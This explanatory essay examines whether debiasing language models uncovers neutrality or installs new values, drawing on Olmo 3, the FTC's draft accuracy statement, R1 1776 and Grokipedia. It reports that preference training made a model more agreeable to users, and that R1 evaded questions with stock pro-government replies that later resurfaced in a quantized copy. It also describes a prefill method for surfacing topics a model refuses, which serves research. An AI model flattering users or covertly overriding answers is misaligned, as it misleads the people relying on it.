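# Whether removing bias from AI leaves a neutral model or a different set of values

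## What bias, neutrality and a base model are

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that a company has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People consult them about facts, politics and moral problems, and many users complain that the answers are biased against women or an ethnic group, towards the left or the right, or away from the truth. Developers respond by changing the data, the training or the output. Some people think these changes uncover a neutral or accurate model that was there all along, while others think they replace one set of values with another.

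The dispute is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a model acquires its tendencies and what people mean by "bias", a word they use in several senses.

### How developers make a language model

*Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of language-model research, divides language-model development into five stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, inference (running the finished model) and evaluation. In practice, developers skip some stages and repeat others. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this process in unusual detail for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also published the training text and the intermediate versions of the models.

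Building a base model starts with the corpus, the text the model learns from. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages that a language detector did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Filtering of this kind is routine. Early pipelines relied mostly on rules. Later ones train a second model to score each page for quality, according to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). Developers have to give this second model examples of good and bad text. For Olmo 3, the good examples were questions with explanatory answers and conversations with chatbots, and the bad ones were a sample of general web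 text.

The team then sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics. To decide how much of each to use, they trained many very small models on different mixtures, scored them on a set of tests, and calculated which mixture should score best. People chose the tests, giving priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the chosen mixture leaned heavily towards science and software. When the team used tests that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding instead, the mixture shifted to match. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight loss on general-knowledge tests to their emphasis on technical text. Within each web topic, they also repeated the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times.

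Pretraining comes next. The program hides a word from the model, the model assigns a probability to each word that could fill the gap, and the program adjusts the model so that the true word becomes more likely. The model estimates P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁, …, wₙ₋ₖ), the probability of a word given the k words before it. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, give the example "In the morning, I enjoy…", where "coffee" should get a high probability, "sunshine" a lower one and "transcendental" almost none. Nobody labels anything at this stage, because the corpus supplies the answers. The human choice is the goal, which rewards matching the corpus whatever it contains.

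A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in its corpus, and nobody has yet tuned it to behave as an assistant. Real releases don't fit this definition neatly. Olmo 3's developers trained it on a further 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of selected text before calling it a base model. About 6% of that text was instructions with answers, and about 8% was worked-out reasoning. Other companies also blur the line between pretraining and assistant training. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported on its Alignment Science Blog that it improved a model's conduct by training it on model-written documents in the style of pretraining text, and that the improvement lasted through later training. Some of the documents were stories about AIs behaving admirably.

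Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example answers. They then use pairs of answers to the same request, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", to make the model more likely to give the chosen kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use such preferences to train a reward model, then use its scores to train the assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo recipe, used 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs, a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining corpus.

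Whoever decides which answer counts as "chosen" has a good deal of influence. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers marked the safe answer as chosen when a request was harmful, and marked a refusal as rejected when the request was harmless. Pairs like these, according to *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), teach a model which categories of request warrant refusal, so somebody must first have drawn up the categories. The effect can be large. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models decline unsafe requests. The base version gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the finished Instruct version 3.9%. (The lowest figure, 3.0%, came after the imitation stage. Preference training pushed the rate up again.)

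Preference training can have effects that no developer seems to have wanted. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a small Olmo 3 model simply agreed with its user more than twice as often after preference training. Nearly half of the pairs of answers used in training came from a rule of thumb that treats a large model's answer as chosen and a much smaller model's as rejected. Training on those pairs alone produced more agreement than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged, so the rule seems to have helped teach the model to agree, even though it has nothing to do with agreement.

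Finally, the company adds standing instructions, usually in a "system prompt", which it places ahead of every conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. Written principles can also be used in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes a long document about how Claude should behave, which the company uses at several stages of training, partly to generate training data. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put the document's length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the system prompt published for Claude Opus 4.5.

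### Four senses of "bias"

In statistics, an estimate is biased when its average over many repetitions differs from the true value. The bias is that difference, E[θ̂] − θ, where θ̂ is the estimate and θ is the true value. A kitchen scale is biased if it always reads 20 grams too high, but only imprecise if its readings scatter evenly around the right weight. A language model that slightly overestimates every country's unemployment rate has this kind of bias.

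Machine-learning researchers also use the word "bias" without implying any fault. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in a 1980 definition that Gordon and desJardins quote, called a bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples. Every learner needs one, and the textbook section *7.6 Limitations* shows why by counting. With m yes-or-no features there are 2ᵐ possible cases, so ten features make 1,024. A hundred different training examples settle a hundred of those cases. Any answers for the other 924 fit the data equally well, so a learner that does more than memorise must prefer some answers to others, usually those that follow from a simpler rule. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the human example of the visual system, which assumes that light comes from above and so interprets a flat shaded circle as a bump or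 a hollow. A model without this inductive bias could not learn anything, so a demand for an unbiased model cannot sensibly mean removing inductive bias.

Then there is unfair treatment of groups, which is what most research on "debiasing" has in view. Rudolph and colleagues cite an early model, GPT-2, that continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". They split such cases by what is wrong with the generalisation behind them. It may be false. It may be true but fragile, as when older people in one country are bad with computers for reasons that do not hold in another. Or it may be true and stable and still unfair to act on: women are on average shorter than men, but a captain who leaves Jan out of the basketball team on that ground has wronged her, since she may be tall or simply good. More accurate statistics would not help Jan. (Nor is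 there one agreed measure of fairness, and the measures can conflict.)

Political slant is a systematic tilt of a model's answers towards one side of a political dispute. A model could be slanted without making any factual errors, through its choice of which facts to mention. Accusations of bias predate AI and come from across the political spectrum. In a Princeton Alumni Weekly excerpt from his book on bias, the philosopher Thomas Kelly observes that critics on the left find racial bias in the criminal justice system, while conservatives find political bias in the media and the universities.

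### Bias as departure from a norm

Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) proposes an account that covers most of these uses, in which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Because the departure must be systematic, a referee is biased if their mistakes keep helping the home side, but only incompetent if the mistakes are random. The standard is an even chance of heads and tails for a coin, impartiality for a referee, and the true value for a statistical estimate. Kelly allows that calling a coin biased is not a criticism, though calling a judge biased is.

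Some borderline cases are difficult for Kelly's account of bias. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* describes a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often against both teams. The referee departs systematically from the rules but does not seem biased. Kelly accepts that some ordinary mistakes, such as consistently mispronouncing a word, look like counterexamples, but replies that he is sharpening a useful concept, not recording every use of the word "bias". Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, denies that "bias" has any non-critical sense. Johnson defends a rival account, closer to Mitchell's, in which a bias is whatever takes a thinker or machine from inconclusive evidence to a definite conclusion, for good or ill. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that this is not the best way to understand many of the clearest cases of bias.

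These objections matter less to the argument about AI than they might seem to. The argument depends on Kelly's claim that an objectionable bias always departs from some standard, and the referee example shows only that some systematic departures are not biases. Anyone who criticizes a model as biased has in mind a standard from which it departs, even if they never state it. The word "bias" comes from lawn bowls, where a lead weight in one side of the ball made it curve away from a straight path. For a language model, somebody has to specify the standard that takes the place of that straight path.

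This also helps explain why accusations of bias so rarely settle anything. Johnson notes that people judge others by norms they take to be valid for everyone, and find little wrong when they judge themselves by the same norms. People who disagree about bias may also be judging different things. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) separates biased processes from biased outcomes: a survey confined to one city is a poor method even if the city happens to match the whole country, and a fair method can still produce a misleading result. One critic of a model may be objecting to how a company trained it, and another to its outputs.

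"Debiasing" is any change to data, training or output meant to bring a model closer to a chosen reference. Rudolph and colleagues warn that the label wrongly suggests there is a single unbiased state, independent of context and norms. What counts as "neutral" also depends on context and norms. It can mean that a model does not depart systematically from its reference, or that it treats like cases alike, but the second meaning does not specify which cases are alike. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a judge who convicts on overwhelming evidence and acquits without it treats defendants differently but is not biased.

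### One picture, three references

Suppose a system draws a picture whenever a user asks for "a chief executive". The figures here are invented. In the corpus, 90% of the pictures of chief executives show men, and in the workforce, 70% of chief executives are men. Under an ideal of equal representation, the share of men would be 50%. The table shows how many percentage points separate what the system might draw from each of these references.

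| Share of men in the system's pictures | From the corpus (90%) | From the world (70%) | From the ideal (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 70% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Moving the output from 90% to 70% brings it closer to both the actual workforce and the ideal of equal representation, so people who use either reference can agree on the change. Only someone who wants the system to mirror its corpus will object. Below 70%, each further step towards equal representation moves the output away from the workforce, so people who use the ideal as their reference will see debiasing where people who use the workforce see a new bias.

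In the top row, by contrast, the system exaggerates patterns in its training data and is wrong by all three standards. Rudolph and colleagues describe a set of images in which cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on it that widened the gap to 68%. Correcting such a model to match its data improves it by all three standards, provided the correction stops there or the standards still agree on the direction of change.

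Even with the three names, some choices remain. "The world" might mean one country or all of them, large companies or every small firm, or this year or the past fifty years. Equal representation is one of several defensible ideals.

People who argue about bias in AI take roughly four positions. The removal view is that bias is something added to a model, and removing it uncovers a neutral or accurate one. The reference view is that raw data is not neutral, but a curated body of true statements can serve as the standard. The replacement view is that each correction only replaces one chosen set of values with another. The degrees view is that perfect neutrality is impossible, but a model can be more or less neutral by a stated test.

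## The view that bias is added in training and can be taken off

On the removal view, most of a model's bias comes from post-training, when a company chooses which answers to reward. This adds the company's preferences to what the model has already learned from written text, and removing them would leave a model that answers as well as its information allows.

Someone who holds this view can accept that the record contains mistakes and still argue that mistakes in a large and varied body of text point in many directions and partly cancel out, while one company's preferences all bias the model in the same direction. Some evidence supports the view. Preference training made the small Olmo 3 model more ready to agree with its users, so in that respect the model was more reliable before the training.

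### The FTC's draft statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, gave the view a legal form. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposes applying an old ban on deceptive business practices to companies that sell AI. The FTC has since 1984 treated a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

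The Commission's reasoning starts from advertising, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The Commission believes AI companies have "explicitly and implicitly" told customers that their systems produce the best output that current technology reasonably allows. Its examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

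Customers have come to expect what the companies advertise. They consult these systems about schoolwork, health, money and relationships, and the Commission cites a finding, from a Forbes column on Anthropic's research, that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. The Commission also calls truth and accuracy "in many cases implicit objectives in requests to AI systems", in a passage quoted by the technology policy group TechFreedom (2026). A company that quietly trains its system towards some other aim therefore delivers something other than what it sold. Its motive makes no difference, and the Commission would apply the same reasoning to a company that steered its model to comply with a state law.

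The Commission's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the company regards as "historical injustices." Suppose the company trains the model to add some women to the list of people who signed the US Declaration of Independence because the politics of the time excluded them. The exclusion was unjust, but the model's answer would still be false. Distortion is harder to identify if a user asks for the ten most important people of the American Revolution, since no single list is correct. PPC Land points out that the Commission does not define where routine fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) ends and ideological steering begins.

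Ordinary errors are exempt. If a model invents a court case because of its technical limits, the company has not deceived anyone merely by selling it. The Commission is concerned with deception through deliberate design choices that serve a developer's hidden aims, so its test differs from the statistical idea of bias. A model that overstates every country's unemployment rate because its corpus does so is statistically biased, but the exemption would presumably cover it.

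A company could keep its other aim if it clearly told users that the system is "designed to produce outputs that prioritize certain objectives" over what they ask for and expect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice would have to be more prominent and persistent the further the system departed from what a reasonable user expects.

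This remedy shows that the Commission is making two claims. The first is that a company should not promise accuracy while secretly pursuing something else. The second, implied by the word "suppression" and by the Commission's warning that a company might "interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity'", is that a model would be accurate if its developer did not interfere. Disclosure can fix the broken promise, but it does not make a slanted model more accurate.

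The claim about honesty is the stronger of the two because it requires only a promise and a hidden aim, not a neutral model underneath. Even so, critics doubt that the Commission has established the promise. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, object that the Commission cites no survey, study or complaints as evidence of what consumers expect. They add that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, which suggests that customers can already tell the products apart. The research centre ICLE examined what the major providers tell their users and concluded that the Commission may lack a viable basis for enforcement. Better evidence could meet these objections, such as a survey of what users expect or a future advertisement that promises accuracy outright.

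The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version as of early December 2026. It voted 2–0 to seek comments, which closed on July 31, and at the end of August the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposed policy statement. A final version would not create new legal duties by itself either. The law firm BCLP, in BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of guidance from an agency. (Critics also challenge the proposal on free-speech grounds.)

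### R1 1776, an attempt at removal

In 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove bias from R1, a model made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading reasoning models, but on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive it refused to answer or recited official positions. Perplexity retrained R1 and released the result as R1 1776, named after the year of the Declaration of Independence. In the model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

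Ollama's *r1-1776* page reproduces Perplexity's account of how R1 originally behaved. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times, declined to comment on the stock market, and expressed confidence in peaceful reunification under the Communist Party.

Researchers outside both companies later studied many such replies. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly. To leave out requests that most chatbots decline, such as instructions for making weapons, they discarded any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. In 97.3% of the remaining cases, R1 produced a ready-made statement favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it refused outright. R1 left its reasoning section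 empty in both kinds of reply, whereas on other prompts it typically reasoned first and then gave a coherent answer.

To change this, Perplexity asked human experts to list topics that the Chinese authorities censor, and they came up with about 300. It then built a program to recognise those topics in several languages, and used it to pick out 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let the company train on their questions. For these prompts it gathered what it calls "factual responses", each with a chain of reasoning, and trained R1 on the pairs.

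So the retraining needed newly chosen answers. Perplexity describes finding them as one of its biggest challenges, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose exactly where they came from. Perplexity trained the finished model further rather than returning R1 to some earlier, uncensored version.

By the measure Perplexity chose, the retraining worked very well. The company gave several models more than 1,000 prompts on censored topics, and human and AI judges rated how far each reply evaded the question. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the judges found that the original R1 censored its replies to about 85% of the prompts and R1 1776 censored none. OpenAI's GPT-4o also scored 0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5%. The retraining did little damage to performance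 on four tests of language and mathematics. The largest gap was on a set of competition problems, where R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%. Naseh and colleagues also found no censorship when they gave R1 1776 their own prompts.

These tests show that R1 1776 answers the questions, but they can't show that its answers are right, because the judges scored evasion and a fluent false answer would have passed. Perplexity's promise of "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" therefore goes well beyond its published evidence. It is also the sort of express promise that the FTC's argument depends on. The independent test is further limited because Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that three American models accepted. This in effect made those models' behavior the reference, and it would have excluded any subject that all three avoid.

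Some of the old behaviour also seems to have survived the new training. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted their attempts to draw out censored replies. But a copy compressed by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, again gave refusals that followed the Communist Party's line. Rounding the weights would not teach a model these refusals, so they had probably stayed in the weights and the new training had only overridden them.

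### What removal would require

The removal view is true of a model as a whole only if the model had an earlier state without the bias, that state was closer to the truth, and removing the bias adds nothing new.

Whether an earlier state exists depends largely on how the bias got in. If it came from an instruction in a system prompt, the company can delete the instruction and the model goes back to behaving as it did without it. The smaller models that Rager and colleagues studied are a similar case. They are variants of Llama 3.3, an American model from Meta, so anyone can inspect the model that DeepSeek's version was built on. That original is uncensored only by comparison, because Rager and colleagues found that it also refuses to discuss some topics, though a substantially different set.

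A slant that developed over many thousands of preference pairs is harder to undo this way, because no earlier version of the model is identical except for the slant. Going back to the base model means losing the assistant behavior. The base model is also much more likely to give unsafe answers, and few people would call that neutral.

The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF go further and deny that there is any unaltered baseline the FTC could direct developers to return to. The Commission describes AI models as working to "distill all of human knowledge". The groups answer that a language model represents statistical patterns in text. In the strict technical sense, it is accurate when its probabilities match those of the text it learned from, and it can match that text perfectly and still repeat its errors. A model trained only to match text also behaves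 strangely and is unsuitable for many useful tasks. Developers have to post-train it to answer questions and take turns in a conversation, which requires deciding which answers are better. The groups conclude that no stage in a model's development is purely factual. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen makes a similar complaint about how the Commission understands AI systems.

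This seems right as an argument that the whole is not neutral. It also weakens the hope that errors in the record will cancel out, since the corpus is itself a selection. When developers have filtered and weighted the text, as the Olmo 3 team did, its errors could easily lean in one direction.

The reply shows that developers make choices at every stage, but not that every stage is equally far from the truth on every question. Rewarding a model for correct arithmetic is a choice, and it makes the model more accurate. The groups accept that individual facts in a model's output can be accurate or inaccurate. They reject the idea of accuracy for a language model's behaviour as a whole, which they compare to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is "accurate". One can therefore still ask which version of a model answers a particular question better.

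Either the earlier or the later version of a model can be the better one. The earlier version was better in the case of the Olmo model that learned to agree with its users. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That is a strong reading of a draft about undisclosed steering, but the Center is right that correcting bias need not reduce accuracy. When a system exaggerates the share of men among chief executives, correcting it to match the actual share makes it both fairer to women and more accurate.

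The remaining premise, that removal adds nothing, is false for R1 1776. R1 had no finished answer about Taiwan beneath its original statement for Perplexity to uncover. The new reply to the Nvidia question lists five groups of factors, from supply chains to military conflict, and predicts that the shares "would almost certainly plummet" in the short term. Under the label "Western Perspective", it adds that democratic societies widely support Taiwan's right to self-determination, but it has no matching item for Beijing's position on that question. The new answer is far better than the original, and the label is at least candid. Still, the training answers helped to determine which factors were included, how confident the forecast sounded and whose perspective was labelled. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, which supports the project, describes it as an effort to make a model "reflect the user's values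 instead" of its developer's, a different aim from uncovering a model with no values.

### Undoing a particular override

Even so, R1's original reply on Taiwan was a fault rather than just another point of view. The user had asked about a share price and received a statement about sovereignty. A Chinese official and an American investor could disagree about everything in that statement and still agree that it did not answer the question. They could tell by comparing the reply with the question, without knowing what a perfectly neutral model would have said.

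R1 also skipped the reasoning it wrote for other prompts, its replies followed a template, and comparable models answered the same prompts. There was a known outside cause as well, since China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values". Any one of these signs could mislead on its own. A model might skip its reasoning because a question is easy, and other models might answer because they all share a fault. Together, the signs make a strong case that DeepSeek had trained R1 to override its usual way of answering on a limited set of subjects.

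Researchers can also look for overrides they don't suspect. Rager and colleagues built a program that supplies the opening words of a model's reply, lets the model continue, and uses the results to identify the topics the model refuses to discuss. In one trial, the program found 31 of 36 such topics within 1,000 prompts. Their result with the compressed copy is a reason to repeat this kind of search whenever somebody alters a model, even if the change has nothing to do with politics.

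If the override is an instruction in a system prompt, people could find it by reading the prompt. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose the FTC's proposal, suggest that the law might require companies to publish their system prompts. The text already exists, and a company could release it without declaring that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts. Publishing prompts would not reveal anything trained into a model's weights, such as the override in a downloaded copy of R1.

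Bias would be much harder to detect in a model that reasons at length about Taiwan, answers every question and makes no false statements, but regularly picks the facts that favour one side. Such a model would have passed Perplexity's test for evasion, and its answers would contain no empty space or stock phrase that revealed the bias. To correct it, somebody would have to say which facts a good answer should have included.

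## The view that a corrected body of true statements can be the reference

People who hold the reference view want someone to correct the errors in the training text, and would count a model as biased when its answers departed from the corrected text. They don't expect that removing a company's preferences would leave an accurate model, because the raw text is full of errors.

This view is most clearly attractive when a model answers questions about Taiwan truthfully but selectively, because a critic with a good reference could point to what the model left out. How well this works depends on who assembles the reference and what developers do with it.

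### Training on a reference and checking against one

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, announced an ambitious version of this idea on June 20, 2025. Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, quotes Musk's plan to have the next Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain Grok on the result. Musk wanted to do this because, he said, any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage". According to The Decoder, he had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Business Today (2025) reports that he also asked users to submit "divisive facts" for the training, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

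This plan relies on a model trained on the uncorrected text to correct it. The model can still find some mistakes, as people who grow up with flawed books do. It can compare sources, redo arithmetic and detect contradictions within a page, but it will do worse on an error that most of its sources share. "Missing information" is harder still to correct, because any page leaves out almost everything, and someone has to decide which omissions matter.

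*Truthful AI* (2021) makes a more cautious case, proposing standards for what AI systems may assert and institutions to apply them. Mainly, systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that they should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A chatbot would fail this standard if it gave the wrong boiling point for water, but not if it repeated a careful measurement that scientists later revised. Negligent falsehoods are easier to judge than lies because nobody has to work out what the system believed or intended. The institutions would evaluate systems both before release and in use. The paper acknowledges that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship.

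Like Musk's plan, *Truthful AI* suggests training on curated data. In Musk's plan, the model learns nearly everything from the corrected text, including which subjects to bring up and how often. The reference has a much smaller role under a negligent-falsehood standard, where a judge uses it to check one statement at a time. A model could pass every such check while telling only one side of a story.

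### How TruthfulQA settled what was true

Even a small reference requires many choices. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built one called *TruthfulQA*, with 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They chose questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They also tested many of their draft questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and removed most of those it reliably answered correctly. A model's score therefore shows how well it avoids popular errors, which may differ from how often it correctly answers the questions people usually ask.

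Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it was literally true of the real world, so a claim that holds only within astrology or a religious tradition counted as false. "I have no comment" counted as truthful because it asserts nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving that answer every time, so they scored informativeness separately. For each question they listed true and false answers and cited a supporting source, which was often another reference work, Wikipedia.

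The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues point out that this is expected if models learn false answers from their training text, because a bigger model imitates that text better. They thought training towards a goal other than imitation was more promising than making models larger. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the result still supports the starting point of the reference view, because it shows that a model can become less truthful as it gets better at imitating its corpus.

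The test later needed correcting. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version about 80% of the time with the question hidden. The wording of the options gave many answers away, so a model could have scored well by learning what a careful answer sounds like. The test's creators responded with a revised version. A public reference should work roughly this way, although the flaw had been there for more than three years.

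### Which claims a reference can settle

Lin and colleagues could settle the coughing question because doctors agree about it. Other subjects can usefully be ranked by how far people with opposed politics would accept the same check.

| Kind of claim | What settles a dispute | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a machine-checked proof | A program verifies every step from stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement expresses what people meant |
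| A measurement, such as an unemployment rate | Someone repeats the measurement or inspects the method | Definitions, such as who counts as unemployed |
| A recorded event, such as the signing of a law | Documents, recordings and witnesses | Gaps in the record, and what to call the event |
| A causal claim about society, such as whether a law cut crime | Comparisons between places or periods | What would have happened without the law |

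The order isn't strict, since a well-documented event is easier to establish than a delicate measurement. But claims in the last row are clearly harder to establish than those above it. Two economists can agree on every crime figure and still disagree about whether a law brought crime down, because nobody can observe the same state in the same years without the law. Evidence can still rule out some answers and make others much more likely. The editors of a reference on such questions would have to report a range of findings and their strength, and decide how much room a minority view deserves.

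### Wikipedia's rules on viewpoints and sources

Wikipedia has worked on that problem for a quarter of a century, and its solution is to avoid asking volunteers to decide what is true. Its neutral point of view rule requires them to present the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) draws eight tests from this rule. Among other things, an article should separate facts from opinions, avoid exaggerating fringe views, and not state seriously contested claims as fact. A companion rule against original research encourages editors to use secondary sources such as newspapers and books.

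Under these rules, what counts as neutral depends on which sources count as reliable. Editors keep a list of 880 web domains whose reliability they have often debated, with labels such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". According to *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), nobody strictly enforces the list, but it discourages editors from citing sources in the lower categories. If editors moved a large newspaper to another category, what counts as a proportionate account of many disputes would also change.

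Critics therefore concentrate on the sources. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became a leading critic of the site, has argued that it should treat The Epoch Times as reliable (DiResta, *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*). Musk has objected to its use of The New York Times and NPR (Paoli, 2025, *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*). Paoli also cites a 2024 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, which found that Wikipedia tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians more positively than right-leaning ones. The Institute called this "suggestive evidence" of bias, which seems fair, since the difference in tone might partly reflect what the politicians did.

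### What Grokipedia changed

On October 27, 2025, xAI released Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok and the closest thing to a public trial of Musk's plan. Musk had said that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, work out what was true, half true, false or missing, and then rewrite the page accordingly. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) quotes Musk describing the instruction to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

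In Grokipedia's first days, Grok had left much of the text from Wikipedia unchanged. Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the total, and found that 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia as the source xAI had adapted. On a measure of similarity in meaning, these articles averaged 0.90 against their Wikipedia originals, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some copied articles had no notice, including one on an Indian power station that repeats Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996".

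Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, estimated that a Wikipedia page with few readers had a 0.5% chance of appearing in Grokipedia, and one with very many readers an 83% chance. Among the pages that appeared, Grok more often rewrote those with many references and those where Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing one another's changes. The rewritten pages gave largely the same account of who did what to whom, but differed more in their praise and their language of conflict.

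Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, focused on prominent and disputed subjects by starting with Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages. They matched 17,790 of these to Grokipedia articles and found two groups, with 34% of the pairs very similar and 66% clearly different. Grokipedia had 20 references per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 35. Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources overall. Both findings can be true because Grokipedia's articles are much longer.

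Those sources were of mixed quality. Sites that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally reliable" supplied 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while sites they rate "generally unreliable" supplied 2.9% and 5.4%. Blacklisted sources appeared in 0.6% of the Wikipedia articles and 5.5% of the Grokipedia ones. These ratings favour Wikipedia, since its own community made them. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for an arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia.) But in an independent set of ratings, better-rated sites also supplied more of Wikipedia's citations (27.4%) than of Grokipedia's (21.3%). However, 19 of Grokipedia's hundred most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

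The studies measure different aspects of political slant. Mohammadi and Yasseri scored the news outlets that each article cites. Among the heavily rewritten articles, the average score moved right, and across the sample the shift was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art. Many individual articles moved left, and Grokipedia's most-cited outlets still leaned left overall. Vlahos and colleagues asked four AI models to rate articles on 1,394 politicians from many countries. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, against 29.7% of the Wikipedia ones. The Grokipedia articles were more favorable to politicians on the economic right, and the Wikipedia articles to those with liberal positions on LGBT rights and immigration. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased. But the models differed widely on how much bias there was. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9%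 of all the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, and nobody compared their ratings with human ones.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares American politicians' biographies in Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. Across 1,022 politicians, those with more conservative voting records in Congress had biographies that read as more conservative, and this relationship was about twice as steep in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies moved left in Grokipedia and the most conservative ones' moved right. This does not look like simple favouritism towards one party, although in February 2026 89% of the Republican biographies read as more conservative in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, while the Democratic ones hardly moved on average. Koch and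 Posztos suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician in the voice of their supporters.

Koch and Posztos give the example of Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who signed a strict abortion law in 2019. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report the signing, but Grokipedia opens the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Both versions would pass a check for false statements, yet the program's estimate that the author supports conservatives rises from almost zero for Wikipedia's version to almost one for Grokipedia's. The added words are accurate and arguably useful, and the program can't distinguish describing a politician's position from sharing it, as Koch and Posztos acknowledge.

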